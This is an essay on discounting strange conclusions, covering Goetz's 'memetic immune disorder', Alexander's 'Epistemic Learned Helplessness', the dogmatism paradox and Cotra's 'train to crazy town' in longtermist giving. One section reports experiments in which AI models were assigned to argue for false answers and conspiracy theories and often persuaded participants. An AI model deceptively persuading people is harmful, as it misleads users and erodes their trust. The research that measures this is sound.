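# Epistemic learned helplessness and the "train to crazy town": arguments for distrusting persuasive cases for strange conclusions

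## Weirdness as a reason for doubt, and reason as a "memetic immune disorder"

People sometimes reject a conclusion even though they cannot find a flaw in the argument for it. Suppose an acquaintance explains that, on one interpretation of quantum mechanics, nobody ever experiences their own death, so seat belts are pointless. A listener who knows no physics might follow each step, find nothing wrong, and still fasten her seat belt.

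Most people would call that sensible, though her only objection is that the conclusion is bizarre. She is practicing weirdness discounting, which means giving a claim less belief, or less influence on action, because it sounds strange. The best-known writing about it comes from two overlapping groups, the readers of LessWrong (an online forum about reasoning) and the effective altruism movement, whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. The main examples are Phil Goetz's *Reason as memetic immune disorder* (2009), Scott Alexander's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013) and a remark by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who in 2021 compared a line of moral reasoning to a "train going to crazy town".

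The listener might think the conclusion is probably false and the argument has a flaw somewhere, or she might give the conclusion a fair chance of being true but still decline to take a major risk on it. To justify the first response, she has to show that strange conclusions turn out false more often than the arguments for them suggest. She can justify the second by pointing to the harm a mistake would do.

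In probability theory, strangeness might affect her belief through the prior or the likelihood ratio. The prior is the probability she gives the claim before she hears the argument. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives the new odds. Suppose she starts at odds of 1 to 10,000 on the claim about death, and thinks she would be ten times as likely to hear such a neat argument if the claim were true as if it were false. Her new odds should be 1 to 1,000, which is higher than before but still very low. So she can give an argument its full weight, find no flaw in it, and still reject the conclusion.

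Strangeness can enter this calculation as a low prior. It can also enter as a low likelihood ratio, if clever people can build equally neat arguments for false claims, and Alexander's essay is about that possibility. She should not count the same strangeness twice, by starting from a low prior because the claim is odd and then lowering the result for the same reason.

### The absurdity heuristic and its opposite

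The crudest form of discounting is the absurdity heuristic, the habit of judging a claim false because it seems absurd, without examining the case for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher whose essays gave LessWrong its start, described it in *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007) as the mirror image of the representativeness heuristic, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how closely it resembles the typical case. He granted that the habit usually works, as when someone dismisses a claim that an object will fall upward.

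Yudkowsky thought this habit goes wrong when someone has better information and ignores it. A person who can calculate that a helium balloon will rise should trust the calculation, however odd the sight seems. The same applies to less exact information. He thought people make this mistake when they know that medicine cures and, simply for that reason, reject studies finding no benefit from extra medical spending. The habit also fails when the surface appearance of the world changes, which he thought happens over any fifty years. In 1913, prosecutors accused the radio pioneer Lee de Forest of fraud for telling investors that the human voice would soon cross the Atlantic.

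Yudkowsky drew a much stronger claim from such cases, that over the last few centuries people would have predicted the future better by saying "I don't know" than by saying "absurd". A commenter objected that events that seemed absurd before they happened are a self-selected sample. The objection seems right, because a fair test would also count the absurd-sounding predictions that failed, and Yudkowsky did not count them.

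Alexander later raised a different difficulty in Astral Codex Ten's *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*. He had mocked a Saudi plan for a skyscraper as long as Ireland, and a reader asked whether mockery was an argument. Alexander replied that even a careful cost estimate would rest on a judgement of absurdity. It would depend on the assumption that the Saudis cannot build ten times more cheaply than everyone else, which depends in turn on the assumption that they are not hiding some amazing construction technology, and so on until the arguer reaches something too silly to discuss. If so, nobody can do without absurdity judgements, and the practical problem is deciding when to stop questioning assumptions. Alexander's main suggestion, which he called part of a mediocre answer, was to track how often one's predictions come true. Someone whose "one per cent" events happen a third of the time is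 stopping too soon.

On LessWrong, the ideal behind Yudkowsky's complaint is called "taking ideas seriously". In *Taking Ideas Seriously*, Will Newsome (2010) described a person's beliefs as a web and defined the skill as changing one belief, then changing every other belief it affects and acting accordingly. The opposite is compartmentalisation, which means keeping a belief from affecting your other beliefs and your actions. Newsome's examples included statisticians who play the lottery. He also listed ideas he thought deserved more serious treatment, including existential risk and cryonics, the freezing of the dead in hope of later revival.

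Newsome warned that some ideas damage the mind that holds them, and according to a note now at the top of the post, he no longer endorses it. One commenter defended keeping beliefs in separate compartments, arguing that everyone holds at least one bad idea and that compartments limit the damage, as they limit flooding in a warship. His example was a biochemist who, in the commenter's view, let his faith into his science and wrote a whole book of bad arguments against evolution. Another commenter replied that a ship with compartments is still a poor one if the crew stops repairing small holes because each floods only one room. Both points hold, and which matters more depends on how good a person is at finding flaws in their own beliefs.

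### Goetz's argument

Goetz reached the same question while reading *The Year of Living Biblically*, in which A.J. Jacobs tries to obey every commandment in the Bible for a year and finds many of them illegal, impossible or embarrassing. Goetz observed that between a third and a half of Americans call the Bible the word of God, but hardly any of them seem troubled by such commandments.

People who convert as adults often behave differently. Goetz grew up hearing missionaries tell of new converts in remote places who read the Bible for the first time and did what it said. These converts insisted on following Old Testament commandments and expected God to cure their diseases. The people at home laughed a little at their naivety.

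Goetz explains this by analogy with immunity. He uses "meme" to mean an idea that spreads from person to person. A people that has lived with a meme for centuries develops "antibodies" to it, chiefly an unspoken agreement about which parts nobody has to act on. Children learn this agreement along with the idea, while converts learn only the idea. Memetic immunity consists of these protective habits and blind spots. Goetz thought he had seen an extreme case at a talk by an assistant to the Dalai Lama. The assistant could barely make sense of questions about what his beliefs implied outside the setting where he had learned them.

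Becoming slightly more rational can make a person behave worse, because the antibodies are gaps in attention, often illogical ones, rather than counterarguments. Someone who learns to look for inconsistencies will find such a gap and close it. They may still believe the dangerous idea after the same scrutiny, and then nothing stops them from acting on it. Goetz allowed that the reverse can also happen, when someone reasons out what a meme implies they should do but doesn't notice the protective blind spot.

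The logic is fine, because correcting only one of two errors that cancel out can make things worse. A man whose watch runs ten minutes fast, and who always leaves ten minutes late, catches his bus until somebody corrects the watch. The theory is also more about action than belief. "Antibody" is a kinder name for compartmentalisation, which leaves the belief in place but stops people from acting on it.

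Goetz offered two warning signs that a person has lost this protection. One is deviating from everyone around you, though he added that most people already heed this sign too much. The other is finding your own conclusions repulsive. He put more faith in knowing that people can lose the protection.

### What the education of terrorists shows

Goetz proposed that radical Islam is really Westernised Islam, the work of people who picked up the habit of "seeking logical closure over beliefs" at European universities and then applied it to the Koran. Apart from anecdotes, his only data came from Peter Bergen and Swati Pandey's 2005 New York Times article on 75 terrorists, *The Madrassa Myth*. He wrote that more than half of them had gone to a Western college and only 9 per cent had attended madrassas, Muslim religious schools.

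The article does not contain the first figure. Its figure of 53 per cent covers people who attended college anywhere. Goetz seems to have turned the nine men who attended madrassas into nine per cent. *The Madrassa Scapegoat* (Bergen and Pandey 2006), a fuller version of the work, added the four London bombers of July 2005 and gave the number he needed.

| | Goetz's version | The New York Times, 75 men | Bergen and Pandey 2006, 79 men |
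| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attended any college | no figure | 53% | 54% |
| Attended a Western college | "over half" | no overall figure | 27% |
| Attended a madrassa | 9% | 12% (nine men) | 11% |

So the true share with a Western education is about half what Goetz reported. That is surely far above the share among Muslims in general, and 27 per cent could still be enough to support his theory. But the sample is skewed in his favour. Bergen and Pandey chose large attacks on Western targets, which require languages and technical skill, and they could not establish the schooling of about a fifth of the men. All 12 of the 1993 World Trade Center bombers had some college education, but only two had graduated from Western colleges. The London bombers grew up in Britain, so they did not bring Enlightenment habits home to a Muslim country. There is also a simpler explanation for the men who did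 study abroad, which Bergen and Pandey take from the terrorism researcher Marc Sageman. Students far from home may feel alienated and turn to militancy as a result.

Better data exist on a related question. In *Why are there so many Engineers among Islamic Radicals?*, Gambetta and Hertog (2009) compiled a list of 404 members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world, of 30 nationalities. Among those with degrees, engineers were three to four times as common as expected from their share of university students in Islamic countries. The list is not a random sample, since nobody knows how many such people there are, but a factor of three or four is large. According to an earlier abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Why are so many top terrorists engineers?* (2007), engineers were also heavily present in the Western groups, but graduates in science and medicine were not.

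This looks like help for Goetz, because one can imagine engineers as people who want beliefs to fit together and to do something. Several other explanations compete with it:

- Groups may recruit engineers for their technical skills. At a Washington talk that Carnegie Endowment's *Engineers of Jihad* (2009) summarises, Hertog argued for cognitive factors over this one.
- Engineers may recruit their friends, so that an accident of history grows through personal networks.
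- Frustrated ambition may drive them. Engineering graduates in the Arab world could once count on a state job, as Barekat (2016), in *Tidy minds*, explains in a review of the pair's later book, and the stagnation of the 1970s ended that.

Gambetta and Hertog (2007), in their working paper *Engineers of Jihad*, thought the most plausible explanation was a combination of an engineering "mindset" and the social conditions that engineers faced in Islamic countries. Even the mindset half fits Goetz's argument poorly, because the mindset may lead people to choose engineering in the first place, in which case their education did not strip them of immunity. Among left-wing extremists, according to the abstract of Gambetta and Hertog's 2016 book, also titled *Engineers of Jihad*, engineers are absent and students of the social sciences and humanities are prominent. If training in explicit reasoning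 removed immunity to dangerous ideas in general, engineers should turn up in left-wing extremism too. Their absence suggests that temperament determines which ideology a person adopts.

### Converts, slaves and the trouble with antibodies

The anecdotes also have a rival explanation. One of the first commenters on Goetz's post pointed out that conversion is voluntary. Changing religion late in life takes zeal to begin with, so converts would be more zealous than people born into the faith even without immunity. This selection effect explains converts' intensity well. Goetz's account better explains why the converts in the missionaries' stories fixed on rules that lifelong believers had forgotten, though that detail rests on his childhood memory of other people's stories.

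The more serious objection comes from one of Goetz's own examples. He wrote that Americans have long held that all people are equal, but that enormous blind spots at first kept them from freeing slaves or letting women vote. By his definitions, equality was the dangerous meme, indifference to slavery was the antibody, and abolitionists were the people who reasoned the antibody away and acted on the idea.

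The theory does not distinguish that case from the terrorist's. A "dangerous" idea, in this sense, is only one that would change behaviour a great deal if people followed it. The warning signs do not help either, because an early abolitionist in a slaveholding town deviated from everyone nearby, and many of the neighbours found the conclusion repulsive. Goetz gives a useful reason to expect unusual harm and unusual reform from theory-driven people, but no way to tell which of the two a given argument leads to.

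### Repairing reason, or blaming the group

Anna Salamon's *Making your explicit reasoning trustworthy* (2010) called Goetz's post an example of Ostrich Theory, her name for the view that people act more sensibly if they stop thinking. Salamon, who later co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, a workshop organisation, conceded most of Goetz's facts. She listed early Communists and the Unabomber, Ted Kaczynski, among people whose theories had made them worse. She suggested that Kaczynski's beliefs were no crazier than most people's and that he was unusual in acting on them.

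She disagreed about the cure. Explicit reasoning, she wrote, is like a friend who is often wrong. Nobody needs to gag such a friend once they know which subjects he is bad at, and reason itself can find that out by checking track records. Her advice follows from this:

- Notice where habit or custom gets better results than your theories, even when people justify the custom badly.
- Expect your best theory to contain errors, and approach the question from several directions.
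- Distrust beliefs that swing with whatever you read last.
- Keep your concrete expectations in view beside your abstract beliefs. A Communist touring Stalin's Russia should attend to the sinking feeling in his stomach.
- Let your actual wants set some of your priorities, because people often adopt grand goals that are not theirs.

The sinking feeling is the same repulsion that Goetz describes. Goetz treats it as a sign that immunity has gone, while Salamon treats it as a second source of evidence to question and sometimes overrule, which allows for cases like the abolitionist's. Her approach depends on people being able to discount a source they know is unreliable, but a footnote to her post mentions studies suggesting that they cannot.

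Habryka (2023), in *My tentative best guess on how EAs and Rationalists sometimes turn crazy*, doubted that reasoning was to blame. He wanted to explain several disasters in and around these communities, including the fraud at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and the violent group around Ziz LaSota, and he proposed that the cause was the wish to fit in. In his account, a group forms around a demanding standard, such as helping as many people as possible, and members earn respect by displaying devotion to it. Insecure members display more. Moderate members leave, which raises the standard for those who stay, and the remaining members keep competing until they profess and do extreme things. Habryka was at most 50% confident in this explanation.

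Habryka's explanation only partly competes with Goetz's. Habryka also thought that moderate religions last because groups which drive people to extremes destroy themselves, and that effective altruists are isolated from older communities whose norms "might act as antibodies" against destructive ideas. Both accounts hold that people can lose their immunity to such ideas, but Goetz attributes the loss to thinking too consistently, and Habryka to joining a young group cut off from older ones. Goetz would therefore expect an argument alone to put a solitary reader at risk, while Habryka would mostly expect that reader to be safe.

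For *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, Ozy Brennan interviewed ten people associated with such groups. Most insisted that beliefs were the core of the trouble and that isolation and personal pressure only made it worse. LaSota's followers, known as the Zizians, had argued for years for an unusual theory of decision-making on which one should always escalate when threatened. One man accused of a killing connected with the group seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog. This evidence favours Goetz's view, but it is thin. Brennan knows many of the interviewees personally, the Zizians have no former members to ask, and people may prefer to remember following an idea rather than a crowd.

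Brennan's most useful finding is that groups with a task in the outside world, such as writing software or building a dome at a festival, mostly stayed healthy. The groups that went wrong spent their days in very long conversations about psychology and about each other. Salamon's organisation, which tries its techniques on outside volunteers and drops those that do not help, was never nearly as unhealthy as the worst groups. This evidence doesn't fit either account neatly, but it makes Salamon's remedy of checking theories against results look better than Goetz's remedy of consulting one's feelings.

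*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026), which links to both Goetz's post and Newsome's, extends the subject to mass violence. It counts fanatical ideologies as a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, though it admits that its classifications are debatable. It describes fanatics as people who are absolutely certain, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means. A hypothetical "Bayesian Nazi", it notes, would lack that certainty and could still change his mind. This puts the blame on the refusal to reason any further rather than on reasoning, which ought to weaken certainty. The restraints that fanatics throw off, according to the essay, include empathy and instinctive horror of violence, much as Goetz would expect, but also the rule of law and the separation of powers. People argued openly for those institutions, and examining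 the arguments may well make someone more attached to them.

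## Epistemic learned helplessness: when a convincing argument is no evidence

Scott Alexander wrote *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* in January 2013, after a friend in business complained that he could not find people who believed arguments. The friend wanted employees who would accept a conclusion once somebody had proved it to them, however unpopular or inconvenient. Alexander agreed at first, but a few hours later he decided that this would be a terrible idea.

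He changed his mind when he remembered the pseudohistory he had read when he was young. Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, which rewrites the chronology of the ancient Near East, had seemed so obviously correct that he could barely bring himself to look for rebuttals. The rebuttals turned out to be so devastating that he felt stupid for having believed Velikovsky. Then he read the replies to the rebuttals and felt stupid for having doubted Velikovsky, and he went back and forth like this for several more rounds.

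Alexander stopped being persuaded by Velikovsky after he read other crackpots. Some were nearly as gifted as Velikovsky and seemed to have practically proved their theories, but the theories contradicted each other. For instance, the story of Noah's Flood cannot record both the sinking of Atlantis and a shift in the Earth's orbit. A reader convinced by five incompatible theories can know that at least four are false without finding an error in any of them. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He did not want to spend thirty years learning the subject, so he decided to believe the professors of archaeology and stop changing his mind in response to anyone else's arguments. He called this policy "epistemic learned helplessness", a reference to laboratory animals that stop trying to escape after repeated failures.

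Alexander still trusted his own reasoning in most cases. He applied the policy only to carefully constructed arguments, of a kind known to be deceptive, in fields he knew little about. He thought people with less education should apply it more widely, because any politician or swindler could talk them into anything, and that refusing to believe whatever sounds "weird" was a good defence. He thought taking ideas seriously was a mistake for 99% of people, 99% of the time. He suggested that engineers who become terrorists may be clever people who had never been badly misled by an argument before.

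Alexander's example of good practice was the cautious doctor. Someone had complained to him both that doctors ignore exciting new studies and that 50% to 90% of medical studies are wrong. Alexander thought doctors ignore new studies because so many are wrong, and wait instead for repeated studies, meta-analyses, and institutions to evaluate them. He conceded at the end that people who never learn this caution are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, but are also the only ones who can discover that something basic is wrong.

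### The argument in odds form

Alexander called his policy "the correct Bayesian action" and gave the reason in one sentence. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. In this field, arguments for false claims convince me as often as arguments for true ones.
2. So I am just as likely to find an argument convincing if its conclusion is false as if it is true, which is a likelihood ratio of 1.
3. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were.
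4. So I should keep the belief I had before I heard the argument.
5. In a field I do not know, the best belief to start from is the experts' belief.

Alexander's sentence covers the first four steps. He needs the fifth to get from ignoring Velikovsky to believing the professors.

The evidence in this argument is the reader's own reaction. Somebody who can check Velikovsky's sources has better evidence, namely whatever the sources contain. For everybody else, Bayes' rule in odds form is:

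odds(true, given that I am convinced) = odds(true) × P(convinced if true) / P(convinced if false)

Suppose a reader gives a strange claim a 1% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 99. She then hears an argument for it that she finds convincing. Her new belief depends on how often arguments of that kind convince her.

| Arguments for true claims convince her | Arguments for false claims convince her | Likelihood ratio | Her belief afterwards |
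| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% of the time | 90% of the time | 1 | 1% |
| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | about 1.5% |
| 90% | 5% | 18 | about 15% |

In the last row, the odds rise from 1:99 to 18:99, a probability of about 15%. All three rows could describe the same woman reading about archaeology, then economics, then her own profession. Whether the policy is right therefore depends on both the person and the field, so nobody should adopt it as a general attitude to arguments.

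The 1% already reflects the claim's strangeness, so she should not lower the 15% for that reason. She may lower the ratio only for a separate reason, for instance that the subject attracts people who are good at defending nonsense.

Alexander also went further than his own calculation justifies. He wrote that he would hear out a good argument about the Early Bronze Age, agree that it made complete sense, and then refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that it was right. A ratio of 1 leaves a 1% belief at 1%, not zero. Perhaps he was exaggerating. But a 1% chance matters a great deal when the stakes are high, so a reader who rounds it down to zero needs another justification.

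### Objections from the first readers

The comments on the 2013 post contain most of the good objections. Gwern Branwen pointed out that the rule needs an assumption about which arguments you hear. Suppose half your beliefs are false, but 90% of the arguments you hear have true conclusions, and the bad ones sound exactly as convincing as the good ones. You would then do better to believe everything you hear. This fits the mathematics, because a claim you hear in that environment starts at 90%, and a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves it there. "Stick with your prior" therefore means "reject it" when you are reading pseudohistory and "accept it" when you are reading a good textbook. Another commenter remarked that it would be hard to end up with 50% false beliefs in such an environment.

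A commenter called celandine13 thought that checking strange claims was not that hard. When she was confused about strong AI, she read papers and textbooks and talked to friends who were AI researchers. She never learned the mathematical logic, but she became fairly confident in her picture of the subject. For an interesting claim, she usually checked Wikipedia and one scholarly paper, then read more papers and asked experts if she was still unsure. She could notice when a claim depended on five separate hypotheses or when a study had only 15 subjects. In the table's terms, she was saying that a few hours' work can move a reader out of the top row. Someone replied that some people with science PhDs sounded just as sure of themselves and thought global warming was a hoax, so readers can't tell which row they are in from how competent they feel.

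Chris Hallquist had followed the debates over creationism and Christian apologetics, and in his experience it eventually became clear who was right. He also argued that believing one person's argument means trusting them not to leave out relevant facts, so a reader without time to read the replies should suspend judgement. Alexander answered that creationism is a special case, because he was already too sure of evolution to be at risk of persuasion, and because experts have rebutted creationists point by point, which historians rarely do for pseudohistory. The apologetics example surprised him, since he often found the apologists' defences of particular biblical points stronger than the atheists' attacks. The disagreement is partly about how well readers can judge arguments and partly about whether anyone has written the rebuttals they need.

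The commenter komponisto objected that ordinary people are already too closed to argument. Komponisto would gladly have accepted more homeopaths and terrorists in exchange for a more rational population. Alexander expected many new terrorists and homeopaths for each person who became more rational, but neither of them offered data.

### Whom to trust

The essay is itself a persuasive argument, aimed mostly at amateurs in epistemology. Its own rule implies that readers who cannot tell good arguments from bad ones in that field should ignore the essay.

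This is less damaging than it looks. The steps from the ratio to the conclusion are arithmetic, which most readers can check. The first premise concerns the reader's own record, and Alexander had evidence for his, since he had believed several theories that could not all be true. A reader with no such record has little reason to adopt the policy. The greater danger is that people will apply the policy selectively. Someone who remembers his gullibility only when he dislikes an argument is protecting his opinions, and the arguments that first led him to those opinions deserve the same suspicion.

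Choosing an authority is harder, because a reader who cannot judge the arguments in a field cannot use them to pick one. Komponisto asked how anyone knows which guru is the right one. Alexander had faced this problem with *Good Calories, Bad Calories*, Gary Taubes's attack on mainstream dietary advice. The book terrified him because it made a strong case that the medical establishment could be very wrong. He did not know whether to dismiss it as another Velikovsky or stop trusting the establishment, and if he did stop, how much of its advice he could still accept. He wondered whether he would have to read papers in favour of homeopathy with an open mind. He cut this passage from the edited repost of June 2019, which makes the policy look less troubling there.

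A law student who commented on the repost described a case in which deference went badly. While researching American eugenics, the student found that almost everyone involved had very convincing arguments for compulsory sterilisation. When the Supreme Court upheld it in *Buck v. Bell*, the only dissenter was Pierce Butler, a conservative Catholic who gave no reasons. The student could not say whether Butler's religion, temperament or luck had led him to the right answer. Someone following Alexander's policy at the time would have sided with the experts.

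A reader can judge authorities by their results rather than their arguments, such as whether their predictions come true or their patients recover. One commenter recommended this kind of test. Alexander replied that in the disputes that worried him, the evidence leaves people too much freedom, for example to choose which of several conflicting studies to believe.

### Knowing that an argument must be wrong

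The dogmatism paradox is a related puzzle in philosophy. According to Rodrigo Borges, Saul Kripke presented it in a 1972 lecture in Cambridge, and Gilbert Harman discussed it in print the following year. In Harman's version, as *Dogmatism and Dogmatism* explains it, someone who knows that a claim is true also knows that any evidence against it must be misleading. It seems sensible to disregard evidence you know to be misleading, so anyone who knows a claim may apparently ignore all future evidence against it, which seems very closed-minded. Harman answered that new evidence can make us lose knowledge. If tomorrow's evidence is strong enough that I no longer know the claim, I am no longer entitled to call that evidence misleading.

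Alexander's position resembles a dogmatist's, but he doubts his own judgement and so infers nothing about the argument, whereas a dogmatist is sure the conclusion is false and infers that the argument is bad. Alexander's policy also applies to arguments for the orthodox view, and it lets him change his mind when the experts change theirs. It becomes dogmatism only if he refuses to admit any possibility that he is wrong.

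In *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, Fantl (2018) defended a position closer to the dogmatist's. He argued that people can sometimes know that an argument for a controversial idea is flawed without working out where the flaw is. The listener who fastens her seat belt after hearing the quantum argument for immortality is an example. Fantl held that in such cases people should not engage with the argument open-mindedly, because they should not be willing to lose confidence in response to an argument they know is misleading. Sometimes they should not engage with it at all, since engaging closed-mindedly can be manipulative or ineffective.

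Fantl also thought that being an amateur makes it easier to keep your knowledge while dismissing a counterargument. Ballantyne (2024) questioned this claim in *Let Me Think About It More*. The odds form suggests why Fantl might be right. When an expert looks for a flaw and finds none, that is some evidence that the argument is sound. An amateur would probably find none whether or not the argument was sound, so the amateur's failure is weaker evidence. But this protects an amateur's knowledge only if they had knowledge to begin with, and a Velikovskian could use the same reasoning to ignore the archaeologists.

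McCormick raises a social objection in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2024). When potentially harmful false beliefs are spreading, she argues, there is good reason to engage with at least some of the people who hold them. Alexander's complaint about historians supports her, because if every expert politely declined to answer Velikovsky, amateurs would hear only his side.

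### Do true arguments persuade better?

Experiments can test Alexander's first premise. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discuss their evidence with the AI model GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against them. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect remained two months later. So good arguments can persuade people who are reputed to be hard to persuade. But the AI argued for only one side, and did so honestly. According to Scimex's *Using chatbots to reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of its claims true and none false. The study therefore could not show whether dishonest arguments would have worked as well.

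Later experiments made the same arguer defend both true and false claims. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 people for a two-choice quiz. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, while the AI model Claude or a paid human tried to steer them towards the right or the wrong one. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for it or against it. A fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had an AI or human adviser argue for an assigned answer to questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, in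 a chat of up to five minutes.

| Experiment and arguer | What it measured | Arguing for the truth | Arguing for a falsehood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quiz, Claude | Change in correct answers, from 70.2% unaided | up 12.2 points | down 15.1 points |
| Quiz, paid humans | The same | up 7.8 points | down 7.8 points |
| Conspiracy theories, GPT-4o without safeguards | Average move towards the AI's side, on a 100-point scale | 12.1 points | 13.6 points |
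| Reasoning questions, AI | Share of disagreeing participants won over | 81% | 71% |
| Reasoning questions, humans | The same | 65% | 33% |

The AI result on reasoning questions comes closest to directly measuring the likelihood ratio. Dividing 81 by 71 gives about 1.1, which would raise a 1% belief to 1.1%. For human advisers the ratio is about 2. The quiz figures make truthful and deceptive persuasion look about equally effective because truthful persuaders had far fewer wrong answers to correct than deceptive ones had right answers to spoil. Claude corrected about 41% of the answers that would have been wrong and spoiled about 22% of those that would have been right, which is again a ratio of roughly 2.

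Alexander's premise is therefore nearly true for laypeople facing a fluent arguer on an unfamiliar question. The human advisers were ordinary participants texting a sentence or so at a time, so a lifelong crackpot with a whole book in which to argue is probably more like the AI than like them. The reasoning questions were also chosen to be hard, and people answering them alone did no better than chance.

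The details give celandine13 some support. Jones and colleagues estimated that arguing for the truth gave the AI an advantage of only about 1 percentage point among people who were 50% confident in their original answer, but about 17 points among those who were 90% confident. Confidence protected people mainly when they were right, though the AI could still persuade about 60% of the confident and correct participants to give up the right answer.

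They also separated the effect of the argument from the plausibility of its conclusion. Some participants saw only a one-line message stating an answer, and these messages were no more persuasive for true answers (25%) than for false ones (32%). In full conversations, the AI persuaded people 81% of the time for true answers and 48% for false ones. This result was exploratory and came from questions on which participants began confident, but it suggests that hearing the reasons gives people some information about which answers are true.

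How much an argument changes your mind may also matter. In the first conspiracy experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, but only 7% did when it argued in favour. A large shift in belief was therefore better evidence that the argument was right than a small one. Participants still rated the arguments in favour of the conspiracy as stronger on average, so how strong an argument seemed was no guide to whether it was right.

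Checking individual facts may not protect the reader. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that the most persuasive AI set-ups made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and that 29.7% of these were inaccurate. But the AI in the conspiracy experiments could also mislead with facts. Belief still rose by 10.7 points in the quarter of the first experiment's pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims. Hallquist's warning about omitted evidence applies here. Telling the AI to use only accurate arguments cut the average rise to 4.6 points, partly because the AI then sometimes refused to defend the theory.

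People were more careful about acting on their new beliefs. In the last conspiracy experiment, arguments against a theory cut the share of participants willing to post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points. Arguments for it raised that share by less than 9 points with each of the four AI models, and none of those increases was statistically significant. The participants seem to have behaved roughly like the cautious listener in the first section, who gives an idea some credence but won't risk much on it.

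Experiments also support Hallquist's main claim, that hearing the replies helps. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) showed people debates between two copies of an AI model about little-known scientific and technological developments. The debates raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while questioning a single AI advocate did not improve it. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) likewise found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing one advocate. Still, 57.6% is not far above a coin toss, and corresponds to a ratio of about 1.4. But each debater had only three turns of up to 100 words, and Hallquist was talking about debates that run for years.

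Corrections worked well in the conspiracy experiments. After the first experiment, a second conversation rebutted the AI's false claims, and belief fell by 19.2 points, ending below where it had started. The first rebuttal of Velikovsky persuaded Alexander in a similar way. The participants, however, had the advantage of being told that the AI had misled them, and nobody showed them a rebuttal of the rebuttal.

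In an experiment by Jones and colleagues, people needed feedback to learn whether to trust an AI. When they were shown the correct answer after each conversation, an AI that had been right four times in a row persuaded 67% of them to adopt a wrong answer on the fifth question, compared with 21% for an AI that had been wrong every time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference small enough to be chance. Alexander learned to distrust himself because the crackpots he read contradicted each other, a warning that a reader who stopped at Velikovsky would not have had.

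## The train to crazy town: how far to follow a moral argument

Alexander's policy is for people who cannot tell good arguments from bad. Other people have studied a moral argument for years and believe they understand it, but still do not want to do everything it implies. Ajeya Cotra gave the best-known description of their position in January 2021 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity, in the episode *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. Cotra was then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that expected to give away billions of dollars, and part of her job was to work out how to divide the money.

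Open Philanthropy split its giving among three "worldviews", each a mixture of moral commitments, factual beliefs and habits of work. One focused on helping people now, and another also gave great weight to animals. The third was longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority because so many people may live in it. Worldview diversification means dividing resources this way instead of giving everything to the worldview with the highest claimed stakes. A donor who decides only by multiplying probability by stakes will not diversify. If she thinks longtermism has a 1% chance of being right, but that a million times as much is at stake if it is, she will give it her whole budget.

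This was the reasoning behind Cotra's image of the train. The foundation's near-termist staff got off before reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe) became the only goal. The longtermist staff stayed on, and Cotra added that there might be further stops. The near-termists also cared about future generations, and they funded Target Malaria, an attempt to eradicate the disease, partly because people not yet born would benefit. But they were unwilling to drop every other worthwhile goal because of one philosophical argument.

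### Astronomical waste and the stops beyond it

That argument takes its name from Nick Bostrom's paper *Astronomical Waste*. It starts from the total view in population ethics, on which creating a happy life is about as good as saving one. On this view, a world with more happy people is better. Settling space could produce a population enormously larger than Earth can support, so nearly all the good anyone can do comes from making sure that humanity survives to settle it.

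Cotra thought the argument needed one more premise, that a civilisation spread across space would be very hard to destroy. If instead every century from now on carries a 10% risk of extinction, humanity can expect to survive nine more centuries, and eliminating this century's risk would add only one. If the danger ends after this century and a million safe centuries follow, eliminating the same 10% risk adds about 100,000 centuries on average.

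Cotra had been more in favour of acting fully on this argument before she thought about the stops that came after it. One of them involves what she called fairness agreements, in which imagined representatives of three worldviews each receive a third of the money and can strike bargains before learning anything about the world. The representative for animals would agree to give up her share if there turned out to be no animals, in return for more if there were many.

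The same bargain could be made at the beginning of time, when nobody knows how big the universe will be. The longtermist thinks money matters a thousand times more in a universe with room for a thousand times more people, so he gives up his share of the money in the smaller universe to get more in the larger one. A bigger universe is always possible, so he gives away almost all his money everywhere except in the very biggest. Ours is presumably not the biggest, so longtermist reasoning implies that longtermists should have almost no money here. Cotra suggested letting fairness agreements decide perhaps a quarter of the budget, and this extreme version only part of that quarter.

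The doomsday argument casts doubt on whether humanity has a long future. Suppose that about 100 billion people have been born so far, and that the final total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion. If you think of yourself as a random draw from everyone who will ever live, your chance of being among the first 100 billion is one in two in the short history and one in 2,000 in the long one. Being born this early therefore favours the short history by a likelihood ratio of 1,000. If the argument is right, existential risk may be much greater than it seems, and much harder to escape. Whether people should think of themselves as random draws is disputed.

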